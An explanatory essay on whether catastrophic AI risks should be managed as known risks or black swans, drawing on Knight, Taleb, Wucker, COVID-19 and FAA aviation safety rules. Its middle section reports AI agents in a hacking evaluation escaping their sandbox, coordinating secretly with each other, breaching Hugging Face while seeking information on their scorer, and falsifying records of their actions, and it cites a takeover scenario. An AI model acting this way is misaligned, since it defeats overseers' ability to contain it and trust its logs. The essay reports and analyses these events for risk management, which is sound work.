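# Should foreseeable catastrophic AI risks be managed as known risks or as unforeseeable tail events?

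## What separates a known risk from an unforeseeable tail event?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale. Examples could include a cyberattack that disables essential services, a biological weapon built with a model's help, or an AI agent that its operators can no longer control. Researchers, companies and legislators have described these dangers in advance, but they have few or no past disasters from which to estimate the odds. People who want to manage the dangers therefore disagree about which existing methods to borrow. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have routines for listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely it is and deciding how much protection is needed. Other methods are meant for events that nobody can predict, and they rely less on estimates and more on preparing to survive a surprise.

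Writers often use "tail event", "black swan" and "unknown unknown" as synonyms for any rare disaster, which makes it harder to decide whether to manage a risk as known or as unforeseeable. A tail event is a rare outcome at the extreme end of the range of possible losses, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A known risk is a harmful event that someone can describe before it happens, even if no one can say how probable it is, so the same event can be both a tail event and a known risk.

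### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of petrol or an AI model able to help with a cyberattack. A risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (Leidner, 2015) gives a risk three properties: a type, a likelihood over some period such as six months, and an impact, which a company might state as a minimum, expected and maximum loss in dollars. Its sample risk register, a list of the risks facing a fictional publisher, rates an office fire as low likelihood and high impact, and a cash-flow problem as medium likelihood and fatal impact. For some risks, though, nobody has the data to estimate the likelihood.

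The economist Frank Knight set the standard terms for this difficulty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. (A known risk, as defined above, may be of either kind.) Knight distinguished three situations. Anyone can calculate the chance of throwing a six from the die itself. Nobody can calculate the chance that a particular building will burn on a particular day, but an insurer can count the fires among many similar buildings and charge accordingly. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar cases to count and must rely on judgement. Grouping matters because a business with enough ventures at known odds can treat its losses as a fixed cost.

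Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so a person can always form a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. People also attach a degree of confidence to their one-off judgements and act on it. An analyst can therefore always produce a probability for a danger without precedent, and the dispute is then over whether the cases behind that number resemble the danger in question.

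Uncertainty also differs by source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so study can reduce it, but randomness remains even after study. Knight's example is an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn holds both colours, so he has to put the chance of red at 50 percent. A second man knows that it holds three red balls for each black one, so he puts the chance at 75 percent. If the first man keeps betting a dollar on black at even money, he loses an average of fifty cents a draw. He could learn the odds by counting the balls, but neither man could then predict the next draw with certainty.

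Randomness that comes from incomplete information differs in practice from "true" randomness when people can get the missing information before they act, as they can with many hazards. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about chance, holds in his *Glossary* that the two work the same way (Taleb, 2007). His view is right for a bettor who draws once from an urn with no time to look inside, but not for someone who can look first.

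### Black swans and their observers

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb defines a Black Swan as an event with three attributes. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. The term comes from Europeans' belief that all swans were white, which lasted until they saw black ones in Australia. Taleb's examples include the events of 1914, the end of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the internet, so a Black Swan need not be a disaster.

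Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. Taleb writes that the worst mistake readers make with his idea is to look for an "objective" Black Swan, an event that is a Black Swan for everyone. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who planned and carried them out. In his turkey example, a farmer feeds the bird daily, and each meal is more evidence that humans are kind to turkeys. That evidence is strongest just before the slaughter, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher. The rarity of actual black swans also depended on the observer, since the birds were common in Australia and rare only in European experience.

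Other writers define black swans without reference to the observer. Leidner describes them as risks that nobody can anticipate even in principle, and the AI Safety Book, a textbook, calls them "essentially unpredictable unknowns". The British economist John Kay reads the term in much the same way. In *Coronavirus* (2020), he points out that nobody a century ago thought a smartphone improbable, because nobody had the idea of one. For Kay, the first sighting of a black swan was likewise unimaginable rather than improbable. Knight had set aside a similar category in 1921, "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

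A danger that experts have already written about cannot be a black swan on the strict reading, but on Taleb's reading it can still be one for a minister who has never heard of it.

Taleb argues that since people cannot predict Black Swans, they should adjust to their existence, make their plans robust to error, and put less effort into improving forecasts.

### Grey swans and gray rhinos

Taleb's glossary also defines a milder category, "Mandelbrotian" Gray Swans, named after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. These are Black Swans that people can take into account to some extent, such as earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock-market crashes. People know that these things happen, but they can't work out their properties completely or calculate them precisely.

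In common use, as in an essay on the technology site Stuff, a grey swan is a rare, high-impact event that people can imagine in advance but have prepared for poorly. Taleb's definition does not mention poor preparation. He calls a plainly foreseeable event a white swan. His example, which Leidner quotes, is a bridge too weak for the heavy trucks that an observer in a helicopter can already see coming.

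Michele Wucker, an author and strategist, proposed the gray rhino as a rival metaphor to the black swan, to describe threats that people neglect. Kalb (2016), in *Q&A with Michele Wucker*, quotes her definition of a gray rhino: a threat that is very likely to arrive, would do great damage and is "something we ought to see coming". In the Carnegie Council's *When the Gray Rhino Hits Asia* (2017), she said people have a better chance of acting on a gray rhino than on a black swan because they can see its outlines. She also distinguished it from the elephant in the room, which stands still while everyone ignores it, because the rhino is charging and people can choose whether to move.

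Michele Wucker objects on her website that the black swan metaphor has given portfolio managers and policymakers a convenient excuse for ignoring obvious dangers. She and Taleb classify some of the same events differently. Taleb's prologue presents the sudden end of the Soviet bloc as something nobody could have guessed, while a Norwegian description of Wucker's book, reproduced on her website, lists it among events that people could have predicted. More facts about the collapse might not settle the disagreement, because whether it was foreseeable depends largely on which warnings an observer had read and believed.

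Wucker's cases also count against one of Taleb's stronger claims, that what you know cannot really hurt you. Taleb argues that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, fewer would have lived on those coasts and a warning system would have been in place. He assumes that people act on what they know, but Wucker's gray rhinos are threats that people know about and fail to act on.

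### Thin and fat tails

How losses are distributed is separate from how surprising they are. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, no single case changes the total much, as with the heights of a thousand people. In a fat-tailed distribution, the largest events account for much of the total, as with wealth, where one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a town combined. Taleb calls the thin-tailed domain Mediocristan and the fat-tailed one Extremistan. Two hypothetical hazards, each costing $1 billion over a century, illustrate the difference.

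| | Hazard A (thin tail) | Hazard B (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $8 million to $12 million | $1 million |
| Worst year of the century | $12 million | $901 million |
| Worst year's share of the total | about 1 percent | about 90 percent |
| Average per year | $10 million | $10 million |

An insurer can roughly price hazard A after watching it for ten years, but even fifty years may not be enough for hazard B. If the large loss has a 1 percent chance each year, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.99^50) that fifty years pass without one. The insurer would then have seen only losses of $1 million a year and would set the premium at a tenth of the true cost. Real fat-tailed hazards can be worse than this example, because the largest loss on record may not be the largest possible.

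Taleb's glossary adds that the insurer cannot tell from data alone which hazard he faces. He needs data to identify the distribution, but he must know the distribution to judge whether he has enough data, because a few observations suffice for a bell curve but may mislead badly for other distributions. Taleb complains that statisticians usually avoid this circularity by assuming the bell curve.

Hazard B is still foreseeable, because anyone who knows that the $901 million year can happen can plan for it. Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019), about insurance for emerging economies, distinguishes fat-tailed risks from unforeseeable "black swans". Insurance becomes harder to get and more expensive as tails grow fatter, though catastrophe bonds covering several countries at once have provided some. Countries can't insure against black swans and have to rely on resilience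 and on aid after the event.

A royal flush in poker is a clearer example of a rare but foreseeable event. It occurs on average once in 649,740 five-card deals. Most players will never hold one, but every player can describe the hand exactly and look up its odds.

### Three questions in place of two labels

A choice between "known risk" and "unforeseeable tail event" therefore forces several judgements into one. It is easier to take them separately.

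One test is whether anyone can describe the event beforehand. The description needs only enough detail to serve its purpose. A hospital planner needs to know that a dangerous respiratory disease may spread quickly, but can do useful work without knowing the virus's genome.

One difference is whether anyone can estimate the event's probability. Knight gives examples of estimates based on calculation, counting and judgement, each weaker than the last. When even judgement cannot produce an estimate, formal methods can express partial belief without settling on a single probability.

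*Could people undo the harm?* Reliable odds and a good description of a harm don't tell us whether people could undo it. Knight pointed out that a gambler who knows the odds need not care whether he places his bets in one game or in many, but he made an exception for decisions that put a whole fortune or a life at stake. Averages help only someone who can keep playing after a loss, and the risk from repeated exposure to a loss that ends the game has to be calculated differently.

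| Event | Describable beforehand? | Probability? | Harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in an empty office | Yes | Yes, from counts of past fires | Mostly, since insurance pays for repairs |
| Heavy trucks approaching a weak bridge | Yes | Yes, close to certain | The bridge, but not any lives lost |
| Stock-market crash | Yes | Only roughly | Largely, over some years |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001, for the victims | No | No | Not the deaths |

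The first two questions are linked, because nobody can put a probability on a specific event that nobody has thought of. The third is independent of both.

### COVID-19 as a worked example

People classified the COVID-19 pandemic in different ways. US President Donald Trump called it "unforeseen", a claim that the Belfer Center's *Foreseeable Unforeseeables* disputes. In a Bloomberg interview covered in Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020), Taleb called it a white swan and said that companies had no excuse for being unprepared. In *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, he says he did not coin the term "black swan" to supply "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". The Stuff essay calls the pandemic a grey swan. Wucker (2020), in *No, the coronavirus pandemic wasn't an 'unforeseen problem'*, called it a gray rhino, as did the economist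 Antara Haldar (2024) five years after the outbreak. The classification also bears on official accountability, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) includes the pages with Taleb's definition among its exhibits.

People could describe a pandemic like COVID-19 before it happened. Foreign Affairs' *Coronavirus* (2020) dates the wake-up call to the 2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus. Insurance Thought Leadership's *COVID-19 Is No Black Swan* lists three later warnings. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reported that the world was unprepared for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic. The United Kingdom's national risk register ranked pandemic influenza as a top danger for both impact and likelihood. In October 2019 the US-based Center for Health Security simulated a pandemic caused by an invented coronavirus. Kay had also co-written a book that told readers to expect an epidemic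 from a virus that did not yet exist.

The descriptions were imperfect, since the British register named influenza and a different disease came, but they were close enough to use for planning hospital capacity and protective equipment. They also help with a puzzle in Taleb's prologue, which lists epidemics among the things that follow Black Swan dynamics. People can foresee that some pandemic will eventually arrive even if they can't predict the timing and course of a particular outbreak.

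Analysts could only partly estimate the probability of a pandemic. Strong Towns' *Not a Black Swan* compares pandemics to a roulette wheel and argues that nobody could name the pathogen, place or year, but that a pandemic was almost inevitable given enough time, travel and disturbance of wild habitats. The Belfer Center essay likewise holds that analysts could foresee the severity of the consequences better than the date. A government planning for several decades could therefore expect a pandemic, but an insurer trying to estimate the chance of one of a given size in 2020 was much closer to the position of Knight's manufacturer, who had too few comparable cases to calculate a probability.

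The pandemic's deaths could not be reversed. In *Aftershocks*, Wright and Kahl write that the pandemic infected and killed millions, and they cite an early International Monetary Fund estimate of more than $9 trillion in lost wealth over a few years. Haldar finds that the world was still dealing with the effects five years later. But most governments and economies kept working and could rebuild, so the pandemic was a catastrophe that did not amount to ruin, which is a loss the affected system cannot recover from.

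The description of the threat and the likely death toll were reason enough to stockpile and rehearse, even without a precise probability. The Belfer Center essay argues that earlier preventive steps might have averted the disaster or made it less severe.

### The dispute over AI

People argue over whether to call AI catastrophes known risks or black swans because they hope the label will shape the response. Those who consider the dangers foreseeable want governments and companies to prepare now and to be held accountable if they do not. The Stuff essay takes this side, classing AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks as grey swans because people can see them coming and arguably will not prepare. If that is right, ordinary risk management can begin now by listing the hazards and setting limits on each. Those who prefer the black swan label want planners to distrust their own forecasts. They argue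 that nobody knows what form the most capable future systems will take, that vivid scenarios feel more probable than they are, and that the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide, so they would focus on resilience. Taleb's definition does not settle the matter, because it depends on whether the past points convincingly to an event, and experts have described AI catastrophes that have no precedent. The two sides' remedies also overlap. The Stuff essay calls the dangers foreseeable but recommends what Taleb calls antifragility, which means building systems that withstand shocks or even gain from them. The AI Safety Book discusses black swans and draws on the management of aircraft and nuclear plants in the same chapter.

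## Which catastrophic AI hazards are already visible?

Whether an AI catastrophe is foreseeable depends on the type of catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six that researchers commonly discuss. It traces each from a hazard, such as a model with dangerous knowledge, through an event, such as the release of a pathogen, to the resulting harm. AI companies usually test their models for three of the six: cyberattack, sudden loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By late 2026, the cyberattack and loss-of-control hazards had both led to real events, though not catastrophes, while for biological weapons there was evidence only of the hazard.

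### Cyberattack

A widely read 2018 survey of malicious uses of AI had a separate category for attacks on computer systems. Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorism, trace warnings about AI misuse by non-state groups to at least that year.

The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of its tests are short puzzles that each require a single hacking skill. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them. Real attacks involve many steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

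The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's results of May 2026, a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, so the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress.

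The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network. AISI notes that they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, and that the attacker starts each exercise already inside the network. They show what a model can do to a poorly guarded network once it has access.

It is also unclear how quickly these abilities will spread to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and it has since measured smaller gaps. But it warns that these gaps do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

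AI systems have hacked real companies, but no known AI-run attack has yet cut off electricity or hospital care for long enough to kill large numbers of people.

### Biological weapons

Fear of terrorists with biological weapons is older than modern AI. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the Bush administration became preoccupied with the threat. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* says that terrorists experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality in the following decades, but that AI and synthetic biology will probably let them create pathogens that earlier militants could not.

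By 2024 researchers were testing whether chatbots could help people plan biological attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) compares two studies that seem to conflict. Mouton, Lucas and Guest found in 2024 that language models gave no statistically significant improvement in planning a biological attack. In December 2025 a study from the research organisation RAND found that current models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. Both could be right, because the studies used different methods and measured different outcomes.

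Neither result shows what a beginner could do in a laboratory. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested this with 153 novices, who attempted tasks modelling part of the work of producing a virus. Some had language models from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it did not test models released since.

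The evidence concerns what Chin calls the hazard. No one has documented the event itself, in which an attacker uses AI to make and release a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. The tests also don't cover every step, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, avoid detection and spread the agent effectively.

### Loss of control

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites two later, more technical descriptions of the hazards. A 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues described how useful systems could cause harm that their developers did not intend, for instance because someone had specified the reward badly. A 2023 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues added harm from interactions among many deployed systems.

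Until 2026, the evidence of catastrophic AI hazards came mostly from thought experiments and small tests. That year, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into systems outside the companies that were testing them. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* reports that hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia were breached that year, and names agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, is the best documented.

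### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI reported in August that agents got out, found login credentials left exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents copied four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack.

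Researchers had expected agents to cheat on tests by finding unintended ways to score well, which they call reward hacking. OpenAI says it was already studying this problem a decade ago. Attempts to leave the sandbox were also foreseeable, since OpenAI had built network controls to block unauthorised outside connections.

OpenAI also had more specific warnings, which make this part of the story look more like one of Wucker's gray rhinos than a black swan. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and others succeeded by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service. It made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The escape that led to the Hugging Face breach began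 the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The part that surprised people was the coordination among the agents, which OpenAI also calls unexpected. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

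One of the investigators listed what she had got wrong beforehand, in Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. When she read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, she thought it might be a garbled account of something ordinary. She had also misjudged what they were after:

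- Cotra expected the agents to be looking for answer keys. They had already found a way to generate the answers, but their reasoning assumed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer.
- Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk in order to get information for the group.
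- Agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

The published accounts don't fully agree. OpenAI describes agents searching for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that the attack was mainly about the scorer. OpenAI also says it observed no tampering that changed the logs its graders and monitors see, but Cotra writes that the falsification affected the investigators' own logs in places. The disagreement over logs matters more, because human overseers rely on them to find out what an agent did.

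Some earlier work had considered the risk of agents working together. The 2023 survey covered harm from interacting systems, and Chin's 2025 framework recommends modelling threats from multiple agents. Within OpenAI, one team had seen agents using a message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance before the breach. As with Taleb's turkey, whose slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, the surprise depended on the observer. However, people don't seem to have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves within days, with some assigning work to others.

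There is disagreement about how much the breach reveals about future systems. OpenAI calls it an outlier, caused partly by tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own testing, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. That is reassuring about the use of ChatGPT, but less so about the laboratory, where companies run their newest models before release. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

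Cotra is much more alarmed. She feels the breach is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring newer models into it, while the company hands over more and more of its work. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. This is one investigator's judgement, and the later steps depend on people continuing to supply computers and failing to notice.

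The records contain no example of agents keeping control when people tried to stop them. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it cut off the agents' access and locked away the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), and by 25 July it had stopped running the model altogether. It also found little evidence that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers rather than the automated grader. METR's evidence is limited because some activity was missing from its data and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

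### How likely do experts think catastrophe is?

Because there are few or no AI disasters to count, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's reasons and revised their answers. Each expert assigned probabilities to five levels of severity for the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

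On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. They put the chance at 21.0 percent for misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks (95 percent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, a category that also includes harm from systems acting against human goals. With the survey's "pragmatic mitigations", their average estimates stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

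Taken literally, these estimates are very high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent (1 − 0.9^18). The categories overlap, though, so one event could count under several of them. A cyberattack that killed nobody could also count as a catastrophe if it passed the $100 billion threshold. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10 percent mark.

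The survey is useful for ranking risks and for showing that many specialists do not regard these outcomes as remote, but it doesn't give an insurer a price. The interval around 21.0 percent describes uncertainty about the panel's average answer, and the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

### What the Belfer Center thinks people can predict

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center released a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The imagined event was a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, defined as one that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds. The Delphi survey's threshold was 20,000 times as many deaths.

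Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, told Harvard Gazette that the general form of the attack is fairly easy to predict, since companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber threats. He said the kind of model behind it is also fairly easy to predict and will probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. Developers can filter requests and watch for suspicious users when a model is closed, but not once anyone can download it. Casper said that a keyword search on Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 models that users have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests.

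He was less sure about timing. He thinks an attack will happen eventually and that the risk will be credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already, but he finds it hard to say that a particular event is a few months away. Biological and chemical attacks are more uncertain than cyberattacks because there is less open research on them and there has been no major incident so far. He mentioned an attack in India in which, he said, people had consulted models about making poisons such as ricin, but nobody knows how much a model could help someone who pushed it as far as possible.

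He argues that an attack is bound to come because dangerous AI abilities tend to spread. He expects an open-weight model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest closed models, by around Christmas 2026. That supports the claim that more people will have the means to attack, but whether any of them succeeds also depends on their intentions and the defences they meet.

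The first major attack might not fit any of the three expected forms. A conventional bombing can kill more than 50 people, and Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats similar importance to weapons of mass destruction. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had used AI to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. The article also covers a US Government Accountability Office test, reported on 18 November, in which four leading chatbots produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. None of the real uses it describes had amounted to a mass-casualty attack.

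Some analysts think AI will change terrorism less than this suggests. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves terrorists' operations, and argues that they have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Boko Haram interviews fit that description quite well. But small improvements can together still push an attack past a threshold of 50 casualties.

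### Routes that nobody has listed

A more basic objection to relying on lists of hazards is that people write them. If an AI system is better than people at finding ways to reach a goal, it will find some that people have not considered. Those will be missing from the lists, and safeguards designed around the lists will not cover them. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict that he will lose but not which moves will beat him.

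The Hugging Face breach gives this argument some support. The agents used previously unreported flaws in software that people had built and checked. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers do not yet understand well enough what conditions could trigger catastrophic AI risks. Unlisted routes to catastrophe also don't require superhuman intelligence. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw.

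The argument has less support in biology. As of September 2025, Chin had found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown ways to develop biological weapons. That finding predates the strongest current models, so it may not hold for long.

A known harm can also come about by a new route. OpenAI knew that its agents might try to reach the internet, though it did not know about the flaws they would exploit. After the breach, it initially blocked all outbound connections from the test environments, which didn't require predicting the next flaw. Planners who can name a harm and find a point that most routes to it must pass through can take useful precautions without listing every route. This approach stops working when an agent already has legitimate internet access or can persuade a person to act on its behalf.

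The objection is strongest for harms that nobody has imagined. No test can show that such harms don't exist, but planners can't make specific preparations for them. Their possibility is a good reason to treat any list of hazards as incomplete, but not to neglect the hazards already on it.

### Sorting the hazards

| Hazard | Can people describe it beforehand? | Can they estimate its probability? | Could they undo the harm? |
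|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Yes, including many of the steps | Partly for ordinary break-ins, poorly for a catastrophe | Often for damaged systems, but not for deaths or leaked secrets |
| Biological weapon made with AI help | Yes, in outline | Only by expert judgement | Not the deaths, and an epidemic may be hard to stop |
| Loss of control over AI agents | Yes in general, but not the form it will take | Partly in tests, hardly at all outside them | Yes in July 2026, perhaps not if agents can copy themselves and resist shutdown |
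| Harm by an unlisted route | Only if the final harm is already known | No | Depends on the harm |

Probability estimates are likely to improve first for cyberattacks, because analysts can count the growing number of incidents. But if the losses are fat-tailed, data on many small break-ins may be of little use for estimating how bad the largest could be.

For all three named hazards, the chance of undoing the harm depends partly on whether the model has spread. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once a dangerous model's weights are public, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible, because the most capable models are small enough to run on computers that nobody monitors. Even if only a few people had the weights, authorities would find it extremely difficult to confirm that no other copies existed. A dangerous system that could also acquire computers and copy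 itself without human help would be even harder to shut down. OpenAI was able to end the July incident by locking away the weights because, as far as anyone has reported, they had never left the company.

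## How does aviation manage catastrophic failure?

A new type of airliner has no accident record, so regulators have to judge its safety by counting small failures, which are common, and calculating how often several would coincide and cause a disaster. In the United States, the main rule for an airliner's systems, such as its flight controls and electrical power, is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in August 2024. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is a guide to complying with the rule, though manufacturers may propose other methods.

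### Severity and frequency

Manufacturers first list the ways a system's failure could affect the aircraft and the people on it, which the FAA calls failure conditions. They then sort these conditions by severity, and the more severe a condition is, the rarer it has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | How often the FAA accepts it | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | One or more times in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
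| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times among a number of aircraft of the type | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in a billion |

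### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for the supersonic airliner Concorde and the British rules that followed it. The FAA gives their reasoning:

1. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours (10⁻⁶).
2. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Systems on a new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷).
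3. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure proved impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and still uses the same numbers. The first step used a real accident rate, but the last step assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions for convenience. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident once every million flight hours, as often as all causes combined did in the 1960s.

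The limit is also less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, one failure condition at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of happening, but a hundred of them would cause about nine crashes. The FAA says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that experience has shown they produce an acceptable level of safety when manufacturers combine them with careful design and engineering judgement.

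A failure rate of one per billion hours is too low to check by waiting for failures. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate such rates by multiplying larger probabilities that they can check. In one of the FAA's examples, one part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the other part fails about once per million hours. The chance of both failing is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

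Hidden failures like the first one were a main reason for the 2024 revision. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice announcing the new rule, the old rules did not stop the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with a second failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers now have to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit how long the rest can go unnoticed.

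### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Manufacturers must also assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however unlikely, and design the aircraft so that the failure would not be catastrophic. Even a part that fails only once in 10 billion hours needs protection against the effects of its failure. The FAA makes an exception where any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that a failure would not occur, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

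The Concorde standard already included this principle, and FAA guidance has long included it too. The 2024 revision added it to section 25.1309 itself. The earlier wording, quoted in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, required only that a failure preventing safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable".

The single-failure rule protects passengers when the estimates are wrong. Suppose engineers think a part fails once in a billion hours, but it actually fails once in a million. No realistic amount of testing would reveal the mistake. If the aircraft depends on that part alone, it is a thousand times more dangerous than the engineers think. If the part has an independent backup that fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴), which is still within the limit.

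Independence matters a lot because if whatever breaks the first part also breaks the backup one time in ten, the chance of losing both rises to one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. A fire, a power cut, a design mistake or a faulty sensor that feeds several systems can break both. The FAA therefore treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

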